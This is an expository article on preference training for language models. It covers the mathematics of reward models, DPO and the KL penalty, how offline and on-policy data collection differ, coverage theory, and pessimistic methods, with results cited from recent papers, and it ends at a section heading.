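# Fixed Preference Datasets and On-Policy Data Collection in Language Model Training

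## How language models are trained on preferences, and where the data comes from

In preference training, a language model learns from judgements about which of two responses is better. This stage comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text, and usually after supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate good answers to instructions. One reason for the extra stage is that people often find it easier to compare two answers than to write an expert one, as *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) points out. The approach is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), although in much current work another language model does the judging.

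Preference data is made up of preference pairs, each with a prompt, two responses and a label for the better response. Meta collected more than a million of these pairs for its chat models (*Llama 2*, 2023). An annotator wrote a prompt, read two responses sampled from two variants of the model, picked the better one, and marked how much better it was on a four-step scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better/unsure". *UltraFeedback* (2023), a public dataset that many later projects reuse, has scores from OpenAI's GPT-4 instead of human comparisons. It contains 255,864 responses that a pool of language models produced for 63,967 instructions.

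Researchers largely agree on the basic mathematics for using preference pairs to improve a model, but much less on where the pairs should come from. The usual terms for the alternatives, "offline" and "online", conflate several decisions.

### From comparisons to scores

Call the model in training the policy, and write $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the probability it gives to a response $y$ to a prompt $x$. Most methods assume that every response has a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of a judge preferring one response to another depends only on the gap between their scores. This is the Bradley–Terry model:

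$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of one point gives about 73%, two points 88% and three points 95%.

Only the gaps between scores matter, so adding ten points to every response to a prompt changes no prediction. This means that a score of 3 has no meaning on its own, and that comparisons within prompts cannot show whether an answer to one prompt is better than an answer to another. The assumption also excludes cycles. If judges tend to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce their choices. This is one reason *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) uses a more general set-up, in which an oracle directly supplies a preference probability for each pair. A predicted probability near one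 half can have several causes, including disagreement between annotators (aleatoric uncertainty) and a shortage of data (epistemic uncertainty).

A reward model is a neural network that estimates the scores. Developers usually take a language model, remove the layer that predicts the next token, and put in its place a layer that outputs a single number. They then fit it to the preference pairs by minimising

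$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred response, $y_l$ the rejected one, and $\phi$ stands for the network's parameters. The loss is small when the preferred response leads by a wide gap and large when the order is wrong. This basic form discards any information about how strongly the annotator felt. Meta's team put some of it back by subtracting a margin from the gap inside the formula, a larger margin where the annotator had marked a clearer difference, so that the network had to separate those pairs further.

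### Reward minus a KL penalty

With a reward model in hand, the next step is to change the policy so that it produces high-scoring responses. The standard objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before preference training, normally the supervised fine-tuned model. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference. It is the average, over responses sampled from the policy, of the logarithm of how much more probable each response is under the policy than under the reference. The coefficient $\beta$ controls how strongly training penalizes this divergence. Rafailov and colleagues use the penalty because the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and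 because a policy trained without the penalty can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

Over-optimization is training so hard against an imperfect reward signal that true quality falls while the measured reward keeps rising. The resulting responses get high scores from the reward model and low ones from human evaluators.

Text consists of discrete tokens, so a developer cannot simply differentiate the expected score through the sampling step. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem. The policy generates a response, the reward model scores it, and the update raises the probability of responses that scored better than expected and lowers the probability of the rest. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) was long the standard algorithm. The more recent group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares each response's score with the group's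 average. In both, the policy has to keep generating text throughout training, which takes a lot of compute.

### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, removes both the separate reward model and the sampling. Its starting point is that the objective above has an exact solution. For one prompt and a reward $r$, define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),$$

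where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. A little algebra turns the objective into $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. It is the reference policy with every response reweighted by its score. How sharply depends on $\beta$: if two responses start out equally likely and one scores a point higher, the better one ends up 2.7 times as likely at $\beta = 1$ and about 22,000 times as likely at $\beta = 0.1$.

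Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, which is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues' step was to read the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a formula for the probability of a preference in terms of the policy alone. Put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$, and write $g_\theta(y)$ for the log of the factor by which training has changed the probability of $y$, that is, $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ minus $\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. With the same loss as for a reward model, the result is

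$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[g_\theta(y_w) - g_\theta(y_l)\big]\Big)\Big].$$

So the policy also acts as a reward model. Its score for a response is $\beta$ times the log of the ratio between the response's current probability and its probability under the reference policy, where training began. The loss falls when the preferred response's score rises relative to the rejected response's. This can happen even if both responses become less likely than they were under the reference policy, as long as the rejected response's probability falls by a larger factor.

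At the first step the policy and the reference are identical, so every score is zero and the predicted preference is one half for every pair. After that, the size of each update depends on how wrong the current ordering is. A pair that the policy ranks wrongly by a wide gap gets close to full weight, and a pair it ranks correctly by a wide gap gets almost none. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a version without this weighting, the model could degenerate. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used $\beta = 0.1$ for DPO. At that value, reaching a predicted preference of 73% means shifting the relative odds of the two responses by the same factor of 22,000, which comes to about ten percent a token when spread over a hundred tokens.

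The equivalence to reward-minus-KL applies only to the optimum, and Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* that a given fall in the DPO loss does not guarantee any particular gain in expected reward. The loss also contains only the responses in the dataset. The KL penalty has become a scaling factor on those responses, and no term measures the policy's behavior on other responses. How much this matters depends on coverage, meaning how much probability the data gives to the responses that are important for the trained policy.

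### What "offline" and "online" run together

The DPO formula works on any two responses, whoever wrote them. PPO and GRPO are built around the policy's own samples, but the scores for those samples can come from many sources. Knowing which algorithm was used is therefore not enough to know where the data came from. The terms "online" and "offline" are also used inconsistently. Gao, Song and colleagues (2024) found no unified definition of them in their survey, *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models*. They count RLHF with a fixed reward model as online, while some of the work they review counts it as offline. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) calls its procedure "iterated online RLHF" but notes that this use of "online" is unconventional, because each iteration retrains a new model. Zhao, Wang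 and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, use "on-policy" and "off-policy" for who produced the text, and "online" and "offline" for whether training continues to gather new interactions or works from a fixed dataset. This distinction helps, but real procedures differ in at least four ways.

The responses may come from the current policy, an earlier version of it, or other models. In the original DPO recipe, the reference policy writes both responses. Rafailov and colleagues expected that in practice people would reuse public datasets. For cases where the model that generated the dataset is unavailable, they suggested first fine-tuning the reference policy on the preferred responses to bring it closer to the data. Even responses written by the starting model are on-policy only until the first update changes the policy. Guo and colleagues distinguish this gap, which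 grows during training, from the initial gap between the model that wrote the data and the starting policy. In a small measurement of the gap between models, they found that OpenAI's older GPT-2 Large assigned clearly lower probability to responses from Google's PaLM 2 S than to its own.

Preference labels, like responses, can be old or new. A reward model can score any number of new responses, but everything it has learned about preferences comes from the pairs in its training set. When the policy writes unfamiliar text, the score is an extrapolation from those old labels, whereas a new label is a judgement of the new responses themselves. In Guo and colleagues' online DPO, the policy writes two responses at each step, a larger model (PaLM 2-L) compares them in both orders to control for position, and the DPO update follows immediately. Lanchantin and colleagues also use the current policy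 to write responses in what they call online DPO, but for open-ended instructions a frozen reward model ranks them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses form the pair.

An AI judge differs less from a frozen reward model than the names suggest. Both are fixed networks with a training history, and both can be wrong about unfamiliar text, but the judge doesn't use a scoring function fitted to one particular set of older pairs. Experiments can also be harder to interpret because their "human" labels are often simulated. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) replaces the annotator with a large reward model trained on real human feedback. This model scores both responses, converts the difference between the scores into a probability with the Bradley–Terry formula, and draws the label at random with that probability. This makes it easy to collect hundreds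 of thousands of labels, but it guarantees that they follow the Bradley–Terry model, whereas real annotators' labels may not.

Training methods differ in how often they refresh the model that writes the responses. Lanchantin and colleagues use $s$ for the number of parameter updates between refreshes. At $s=1$ every batch of responses comes from the latest policy, and at $s=\infty$ they all come from the starting model. They also tested values of 5, 10 and 100. Their reward model stays fixed throughout, whereas Asghari and colleagues also vary how often the reward model is updated. Their offline version gathers all its comparisons from the starting policy before training. The periodic version stops every 400 batches of 64 prompts, or 25,600 comparisons, and retrains both the reward model and the policy from their initial parameters on everything collected so far. The online version adjusts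 both slightly after every batch. When human annotators provide the comparisons, the updates usually follow a calendar schedule. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a weekly schedule in which crowdworkers talk to newly trained models and their comparisons are used in the next round.

By default, the prompts and response pairs sent for annotation are drawn at random, while active selection picks those whose labels are likely to be most informative. In Asghari and colleagues' online version, the policy writes sixteen responses to each prompt, and two of them, chosen at random, go to the annotator. A further version uses an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty to guide that choice. Active selection can also use off-policy responses. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) has thirty open-weight models from twelve families answer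 each prompt. A reward model with an ensemble of small output networks scores every answer, taking the average as the estimate and the spread as the uncertainty. A selection rule uses both to pick two answers, a large language model labels the pair, and the reward model trains on all the labels so far before the next batch.

The table places five common procedures on these four dimensions.

| Procedure | Who writes the responses | Labels | How often the loop turns | Choice of items |
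|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | The reference policy or other models, before training | Old | Never; one collection | Whatever the dataset contains |
| Reinforcement learning against a reward model trained once | The current policy | Old: scores from the frozen reward model | New responses every step or every few steps; no new judgements | Random prompts |
| Online DPO with an AI judge | The current policy | Fresh, from the judge | Every step | Random prompts |
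| Periodic rounds of human labelling | The latest policy, often with other recent versions | Fresh, from people | Every round, often weekly | Usually no selection by expected value |
| Active selection from a pool written by other models | Other models | Fresh, from a judge | Reward model updates every batch; the policy trains after collection ends | Selected by estimated reward and uncertainty |

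Some procedures fit two rows at once. Periodic human labelling, for example, normally contains the second row's procedure as an inner loop. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) divides each round into collecting preferences, training a reward model on them, and optimising the policy against that model. During the last step, the policy writes new text, but the reward model that scores it was trained only on old labels. People see the new text when the next round begins. Meta's team said it gathered new comparisons from the latest models before each round of tuning because a reward model's accuracy can degrade quickly once the policy's output shifts away from the reward model's training data. A new round can also keep the old data. Meta kept about 1.5 million open-source pairs in its mixture alongside its own, and the 2022 assistant project added its new comparisons to the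 existing ones before retraining.

The last row is similarly mixed. The data is collected adaptively, with fresh labels and a reward model that changes during collection, but the result is a fixed dataset. Later training a policy on that dataset with DPO is offline preference learning.

The writer, the labels and the timing all change between the first row and the third, so we cannot tell from comparing plain DPO with online DPO alone which change caused a difference. Intermediate versions are needed to separate their effects. Guo and colleagues built one by replacing the judge in online DPO with a reward model trained once, which changes only the source of the labels and keeps the responses on-policy. Lanchantin and colleagues isolated the effect of the responses' freshness by varying $s$ while keeping the reward model frozen.

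## Coverage: what a fixed dataset cannot determine

The DPO loss depends only on the probabilities the policy assigns to responses in the dataset, so two policies that assign those responses the same probabilities get the same loss, even if they differ on all other responses. Theorists use coverage to work out how much damage this can do and when sampling from the policy prevents it.

### Three responses, two of them compared

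Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$, and the reference policy gives them probabilities of (0.5, 0.5, 0). All the pairs in the dataset come from the reference policy, so every useful comparison is between $y_1$ and $y_2$. If judges prefer $y_1$ 60% of the time and $\beta = 1$, the best policy under the reward-minus-KL objective is (0.6, 0.4, 0). The probabilities of $y_1$ and $y_2$ match the judges' choices, and $y_3$ has zero probability because any probability on it would make the KL divergence infinite.

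Two other policies, (0.54, 0.36, 0.10) and (0.06, 0.04, 0.90), also keep the odds of $y_1$ to $y_2$ at three to two. We call them the 10% policy and the 90% policy, after their share of $y_3$. DPO's predictions for this pair depend on the policy only through those odds, so both policies have exactly the same loss as the best one. With more comparisons of $y_1$ and $y_2$, a developer would learn the odds more precisely but still have no grounds for choosing between the best policy and the 90% policy.

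The zero is a simplification, since a language model gives every string of tokens some probability. But a small probability has much the same effect. If the reference policy writes $y_3$ once in a million times, a dataset of 100,000 pairs has an 82% chance of not containing it at all. The KL divergence is now finite:

| Policy | DPO loss on the data | KL divergence from the reference | Largest ratio to a reference probability |
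|---|---|---|---|
| Best: (0.6, 0.4, about 0) | 0.673 | 0.02 | 1.2 |
| 10% policy: (0.54, 0.36, 0.10) | 0.673 | 1.07 | 100,000 |
| 90% policy: (0.06, 0.04, 0.90) | 0.673 | 12.1 | 900,000 |

Sampling from the policy reveals the difference. Two responses drawn from the 10% policy include exactly one $y_3$ 18% of the time. The same is true of the 90% policy, which usually produces $y_3$ twice. If a judge then prefers $y_1$ to $y_3$, the DPO update is about as strong as it can be, because training has raised the probability of $y_3$ by a factor of 100,000 and the policy's implied score for it is far too high. Even without a judge, the sample's log-ratio of 11.5 enters an estimate of the KL divergence, and a penalty on that estimate lowers the probability of $y_3$.

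Sampling works here because the policy has already made the mistake. But if $y_3$ is an excellent response that the policy almost never generates, on-policy data will almost never include it. Exploration bonuses address this problem.

In a real network the probabilities do not move independently, and this can help or hurt. Suppose training can change the log-probabilities only by a linear function of some feature of the text, whose value is 0 for $y_1$, 1 for $y_2$ and 2 for $y_3$. Moving from the reference to the best policy multiplies the probability of $y_1$ by 1.2 and that of $y_2$ by 0.8, so it must multiply that of $y_3$ by about 0.53. The comparisons of $y_1$ and $y_2$ are now enough to identify the best policy, and they rule out the 10% and 90% policies.

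Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, simulated both situations. In one, they described 100 responses by 16 shared features and drew 10,000 comparisons from the first 50. Both DPO and reinforcement learning against a reward model raised the probability of the best response, which was not in the data, and lowered the probability of the preferred responses in the data. In the other, they removed the shared features, so learning about one response gave no information about the others. DPO then raised the average probability of the responses outside the data, whether they were good or bad. A language model is somewhere between these cases, and we cannot tell where from the preference pairs alone.

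### Global and local coverage

The last column of the table is the quantity that Song and colleagues use to define coverage. A reference policy has global coverage with constant $C_{\text{glo}}$ if, for every policy $\pi$,

$$\max_{x,y}\;\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \;\le\; C_{\text{glo}}.$$

"Every policy" includes the one that always writes $y_3$, so the condition requires the reference policy to give every possible response a probability of at least $1/C_{\text{glo}}$. This is very demanding for text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and responses of 50 tokens, there are about $10^{235}$ possible responses, so $C_{\text{glo}}$ must be at least that large. The maximum is also taken over prompts, so prompts missing from the data are another gap.

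Local coverage asks for the same bound, but only from policies that stay near the reference. For a KL budget $\varepsilon$, the constant $C_\varepsilon$ must satisfy

$$\max_{x,y}\;\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \;\le\; C_{\varepsilon} \quad\text{for every } \pi \text{ with } \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big]\le\varepsilon.$$

In the original example, where the reference probability of $y_3$ is exactly zero, local coverage holds but global coverage fails. Global coverage fails because a policy can give $y_3$ positive probability, and no finite constant bounds the ratio of that probability to zero. Local coverage holds with a constant of 2 for any budget, because a policy with finite KL divergence from the reference must give $y_3$ zero probability and can at most double the probability of $y_1$ or $y_2$.

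Local coverage is less reassuring when the reference probability is small instead of zero. The 10% policy has a KL divergence of only 1.07 but a ratio of 100,000. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio, and the logarithm of 100,000 is only 11.5, which is weighted by a tenth in the average. Song and colleagues point out that the ratio can grow exponentially with the KL budget, so their results are useful only where $C_\varepsilon$ is reasonably small.

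### What on-policy KL control buys

Song and colleagues compare DPO with reinforcement learning that uses a reward model trained once on the same fixed pairs. They call the second method online, although it collects no new labels. Both methods use the same preference data, so the result is about the value of sampling the policy's own responses.

They grant DPO a generous assumption. Its implied scores match the true rewards $r^*$ on average over responses from the reference policy, with a mean squared error of at most $\epsilon$:

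$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\big(\hat r(x,y)-r^*(x,y)\big)^2\Big]\le \epsilon.$$

This assumption is stronger than the Bradley–Terry loss can guarantee, since comparisons determine only the differences between scores. Song and colleagues show that DPO can fail even when it holds. The assumption allows the scores of $y_1$ and $y_2$ to be lowered by $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ each. Both probabilities then shrink by a factor of $e^{-\sqrt{\epsilon}/\beta}$, and the lost probability goes to $y_3$ because probabilities must sum to one. At $\beta=0.1$, an error of about 0.01 in each score moves a tenth of the total probability to $y_3$. If the reference probability of $y_3$ is zero, the KL divergence is infinite and the reward-minus-KL objective is minus infinity.

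In theory, global coverage limits DPO's shortfall from the best policy to a constant times $C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\epsilon}$, because no response is so rare under the reference policy that an error on it could go undetected.

For reinforcement learning, Song and colleagues need one further assumption, that the reward model's scores always lie between $-R'$ and $R'$. The trained policy maximises reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, so on that objective it does at least as well as the reference policy, whose own divergence is zero. Its advantage in reward can't exceed $2R'$. So the penalty can't exceed $2R'$ either, which gives

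$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\le \frac{2R'}{\beta}.$$

The policy is now inside a known KL ball, so only the coverage of that ball matters. The shortfall is at most a constant times $C_{\varepsilon}\sqrt{\epsilon}$, with $\varepsilon = 2R'/\beta$. This bound is never larger than DPO's and can be much smaller.

This argument depends on the reward being bounded. If the reward model could give $y_3$ an arbitrarily high score, reinforcement learning would fail on the same example, as Song and colleagues acknowledge. They defend the assumption by pointing out that developers routinely clip or normalise rewards. DPO has no natural equivalent of this bound, because its score for a response is the logarithm of a ratio that has no upper limit. The proof also assumes that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the optimiser finds the best policy for its objective.

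The strength of this protection depends on $\beta$. With $R'=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the bound allows a KL divergence of 20, and the reward model can shift the odds between two responses by a factor of up to $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. If it overrates $y_3$ and underrates the other two as badly as the bounds permit, the probability of $y_3$ can rise from one in a million to more than 99%. At $\beta=0.5$ the largest factor is 55, and the probability of $y_3$ stays negligible. The two methods are therefore sharply separated only when the reference probability is zero, since for small positive probabilities the difference between them depends on $\beta$.

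#### HyPO

Song and colleagues turned the analysis into a method called hybrid preference optimization, or HyPO. Each step computes the ordinary DPO loss on a batch of preference pairs from the fixed dataset. The current policy also generates new responses to prompts from the dataset. These responses are unlabelled and are used only to estimate the KL divergence. The update minimises the DPO loss plus a penalty on that estimate. In the three-response example, this penalty lowers the probability of $y_3$ without a judge.

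The main test used the TL;DR dataset, where the task is to summarise Reddit posts. The policies were two Pythia models, and GPT-4 was the judge. The figures are averages over three runs.

| Model size | Method | Win rate | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
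| 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO had a higher win rate and drifted less at both sizes. At 1.4 billion parameters, the gain of about four points is less than twice the standard deviation between runs, roughly 2.5 points for each method. The comparison is also not at equal KL divergence, so we can't tell how much of the gain plain DPO would have achieved with a larger $\beta$.

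For general chat, Song and colleagues trained the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback. DPO lowered the model's score on MT-Bench, a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. HyPO still had a lower win rate than PPO on summarization. From this gap, Song and colleagues suggest that coverage may not explain all the benefits of online training, and that a separately trained reward model might generalize better than the scores implied by a DPO policy.

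### Coverage that improves from round to round

So far coverage has been a fixed property of the reference policy. It changes if each round of training uses newly labelled responses from the latest policy. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) analysed how it changes over the rounds in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*.

They use a simplified language model. Each response has a fixed vector of features $\phi(x,y)$, and training adjusts only a vector of weights $\theta$:

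$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(\theta\cdot\phi(x,y)\big).$$

Coverage here is defined on features rather than individual responses, so the data need not contain every possible string of text. A policy covers the target policy well if the features of its responses vary in every direction in which the target's do. Let $V(\pi)$ be the covariance matrix of the features under $\pi$, and let $\pi^*$ be the target. The coverage constant is the smallest $C$ for which $C\cdot V(\pi)$ is at least as large as $V(\pi^*)$ in every direction. Let $C(r)$ be the largest value of this constant among policies whose weights lie within a distance $r$ of the target's. It equals 1 at $r=0$ and never exceeds $e^{2r}$.

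Suppose the current policy is at most $r_k$ from the target. It writes $n$ pairs of responses, a judge labels them, and DPO fits a new policy to that batch. Kim and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the new distance satisfies

$$r_{k+1}^2 \;\approx\; \frac{a}{n}\,C(r_k),$$

where $a$ collects the number of features, some logarithms and other constants. A closer policy has better coverage, better coverage makes the next batch more informative, and a more informative batch brings the policy closer still.

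A made-up example shows how quickly this can work. Suppose the starting distance is 3, $C(r)=e^{2r}$, and the batch size is such that $a/n = 1/100$. Over five rounds, the distance falls to 2.01, 0.75, 0.21, 0.12 and 0.11, where it levels off because a single batch has limited precision. An offline learner that draws five batches of the same size from the starting policy is still at a distance of 0.90. It would need about 315 batches to reach 0.11, because its coverage constant stays at $e^6 \approx 403$.

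The batch has to be large enough for the process to start. With $a/n=1/30$ in the same example, the bound after one round is 3.7, which is worse than the starting point, so it guarantees no improvement. Above the threshold batch size, the error shrinks by at least a constant factor in every round until it reaches the precision of one batch. Kim and colleagues call this exponential convergence.

To reach an error of at most $e$ from an initial distance $R$, an on-policy learner needs roughly the larger of $R^2/e^2$ and $C(R)\log(R/e)$ labels, while an offline learner needs at least $C(R)/e^2$. Both need extra labels because the starting policy has poor coverage, but the on-policy learner needs them only once a round for a few rounds, while the offline learner needs more of them each time the target error is reduced.

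The lower bound for offline learning applies to any method that uses only pairs from the initial policy, so changing the loss function cannot avoid it. However, it is a worst-case result, which Kim and colleagues prove by constructing difficult problems where the initial policy is highly uneven and the target is nearly uniform. Further rounds of data collection help much less when the initial policy already covers the target.

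The analysis also shows that fixed data is not always the bottleneck. Kim and colleagues describe a hybrid in which half of each batch comes from the current policy and half from a distribution chosen before training so that no response's predicted score is very uncertain. Two rounds are then enough, and the number of labels no longer depends on the starting policy's coverage. However, finding that distribution requires solving an optimisation problem over all responses for every prompt, which is feasible for a small list of options but not for free text.

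Several assumptions separate these theorems from practice. The theorems treat the features $\phi$ as fixed, whereas a real network learns its features during training. They also require that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly and that some setting of the weights reproduce the target policy. Most importantly, they require the judge to be right on average. If the judge is biased, on-policy training converges on the judge's preferences.

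Kim and colleagues also compared offline and on-policy training experimentally, using models from before 2025. On TL;DR, a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia policy generated new summaries in each of five rounds, and a frozen reward model labelled them. The offline run trained for five epochs on the first round's summaries. On-policy training kept improving, while the offline run levelled off early and then got worse. For general chat, they started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and measured its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that compares responses with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The starting model scored 32.0%. Offline DPO reached 41.3% after three epochs, and on-policy DPO rose from 39.8% to 43.2% to 45.4% over three rounds. Offline DPO scored slightly higher on some other tests, including TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions (57.2% against 55.5%).

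These results fit the theory, but they do not show that coverage is the cause. On-policy training also uses new responses in every round, while the offline run repeats old ones and has more opportunity to overfit. A more direct test is to train an offline learner on all the data from an on-policy run, in shuffled order, so that coverage is the same and only the timing differs.

### Pessimism, the offline reply

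When new responses or labels are unavailable, a developer can still choose how to handle gaps in the data. The standard approach in offline reinforcement learning is pessimism, which means assuming that whatever the data does not support is bad. In the three-response example, a pessimistic learner avoids $y_3$ because the data does not determine how good it is.

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave this idea a precise form. Their method first finds the reward function that best fits the comparisons. It then keeps a set $\mathcal{R}$ of all the reward functions that fit nearly as well, and picks the policy with the best worst case over that set:

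$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}[r(x,y)]\Big).$$

The second term is the average reward of a comparison distribution $\mu$, usually the one that produced half of the data. This term is needed because comparisons determine only differences in reward, so the worst case would be meaningless without a baseline.

In the example, $\mathcal{R}$ contains reward functions with every allowed value for $y_3$, because no comparison rules any of them out. The minimum takes the lowest value, so both the 10% and the 90% policies score poorly. Zhan and colleagues prove that the learned policy is nearly as good as any target policy that the data covers. This requirement is weaker than global or local coverage, because the data only has to cover the target. The ratio for the best policy in the example is only 1.2.

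Finding the worst reward function for every candidate policy is computationally intractable in general, but Zhan and colleagues describe an approximation that turns the constraint into a penalty.

#### A stronger penalty than KL

The KL penalty discourages drift from the reference policy, but *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan et al., 2024) argues that it is too weak a form of pessimism, for the reason shown in the table of policies. The paper adds a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which averages the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ itself instead of its logarithm. This average is about 10,000 for the 10% policy and 1.04 for the best policy. A reward model's error on a new policy's responses is at most about the square root of this average times its typical error on the reference policy's responses, so the penalty grows with how wrong the reward model could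 be.

The resulting algorithm, chi-squared preference optimization, changes one line of DPO, replacing $\log z$ with $z+\log z$, where $z=\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. If rewards span one point and $\beta=0.1$, the best policy under the KL penalty can multiply a response's probability by up to 22,000, compared with roughly 11 under the new penalty.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four responses. The reference policy gives the safe response $y_0$ a probability of one half, and its reward is 0.5. Two rare responses have a probability of $1/(2n)$ each, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. One has a reward of 1 and the other 0, but the learner isn't told which is which. The fourth response has the remaining probability and a reward of 0. About one dataset in seven contains neither rare response, so the learner may well favor the wrong one. With $n=1000$ and $\beta=0.072$, DPO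 then splits its probability almost evenly between the safe response and the rare response with zero reward. Chi-squared preference optimization gives that rare response a probability on the order of 1%. A larger $\beta$ would protect DPO from this error, but it would also limit how much the policy improves when the reward estimates are right.

The altered formula is not sufficient by itself, because its loss, like DPO's, contains only the responses in the dataset and so can't rule out every policy that favours $y_3$. The proof also assumes a cap on the difference between the policy's implied scores for any two responses, including responses outside the data. With $\beta=0.1$ and a cap of two points, the altered formula limits the growth of $y_3$'s probability to a factor of about 20, whereas DPO's logarithm would allow a factor of hundreds of millions.

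In a test on TL;DR with a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, the two methods had similar win rates under standard settings, 56.5% for the chi-squared version and 55.8% for DPO. After four epochs, the chi-squared version fell to 48.0% and DPO to 38.0%. With $\beta$ reduced from 0.05 to 0.005, DPO fell to 14.7% after one epoch and 0.5% after four, while the chi-squared version stayed above 50%. Much of the over-optimization in these runs was therefore avoidable without new data. The test is weaker evidence about well-tuned DPO, which stops early and uses a moderate $\beta$.

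#### What pessimism costs

Too much pessimism is also harmful. For any comparison policy $\pi'$ with average ratio $C'$, Huang and colleagues bound the shortfall in expected reward by three terms:

$$\text{shortfall}\;\lesssim\;\sqrt{C's^2}\;+\;\beta\,C'\;+\;\frac{s^2}{\beta}.$$

Here $s^2$ is the reward model's squared error on the reference policy's responses, which shrinks as the dataset grows. The middle term reflects excess caution and grows with $\beta$, because a large $\beta$ holds the policy back from good responses as well as bad ones. The last term reflects over-optimization and grows as $\beta$ shrinks. The best $\beta$ depends on $C'$, which the developer doesn't know, and Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose the best $\beta$ from the data. A default choice works for all comparison policies at once, but with a somewhat weaker guarantee.

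The guarantee also depends on the Bradley–Terry model. If preferences can form cycles, there may be no best response, and the natural goal is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Huang and colleagues construct two problems in which the data covers such a policy well, and prove that every offline algorithm fails on at least one of them by a fixed margin, no matter how many comparisons it has. Verifying that no other policy beats a given policy requires comparing it with its strongest opponents, and the data may not cover them.

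Even a perfectly tuned pessimistic learner competes only with policies that the data covers. Suppose that $y_3$ is the best response. At $\beta=0.1$, a lead of 1.4 points would justify raising its probability from one in a million to about one half. The pessimistic learner still keeps it rare, because the dataset would be identical if $y_3$ were worthless. Distinguishing the two cases requires a judgement of $y_3$ itself.

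## Why responses from the current model help: the experiments

Fitting a reward model to a fixed preference dataset and then optimizing a policy against it usually produces a better policy than training on the pairs directly with DPO. This is puzzling because the reward model adds no new human judgements, and DPO can learn from the same pairs and start from the same pretrained network. By the data processing inequality, processing a dataset can lose information but cannot add any.

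Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) made the puzzle precise in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. Suppose the reward model can represent all the scoring functions that policies imply in DPO, and no others. Fitting the reward model is then the same problem as fitting the policy. The reinforcement learning step looks for the policy that best trades the fitted reward against KL divergence. That policy's implied scores equal the fitted reward, so it is the policy DPO would have found. The proof assumes perfect optimisation and a network that can represent the best-fitting policy, but it holds for any amount of data and any coverage. In the three-response example, the reward model can score $y_3$ wrongly just as the policy can.

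### The Google DeepMind comparison

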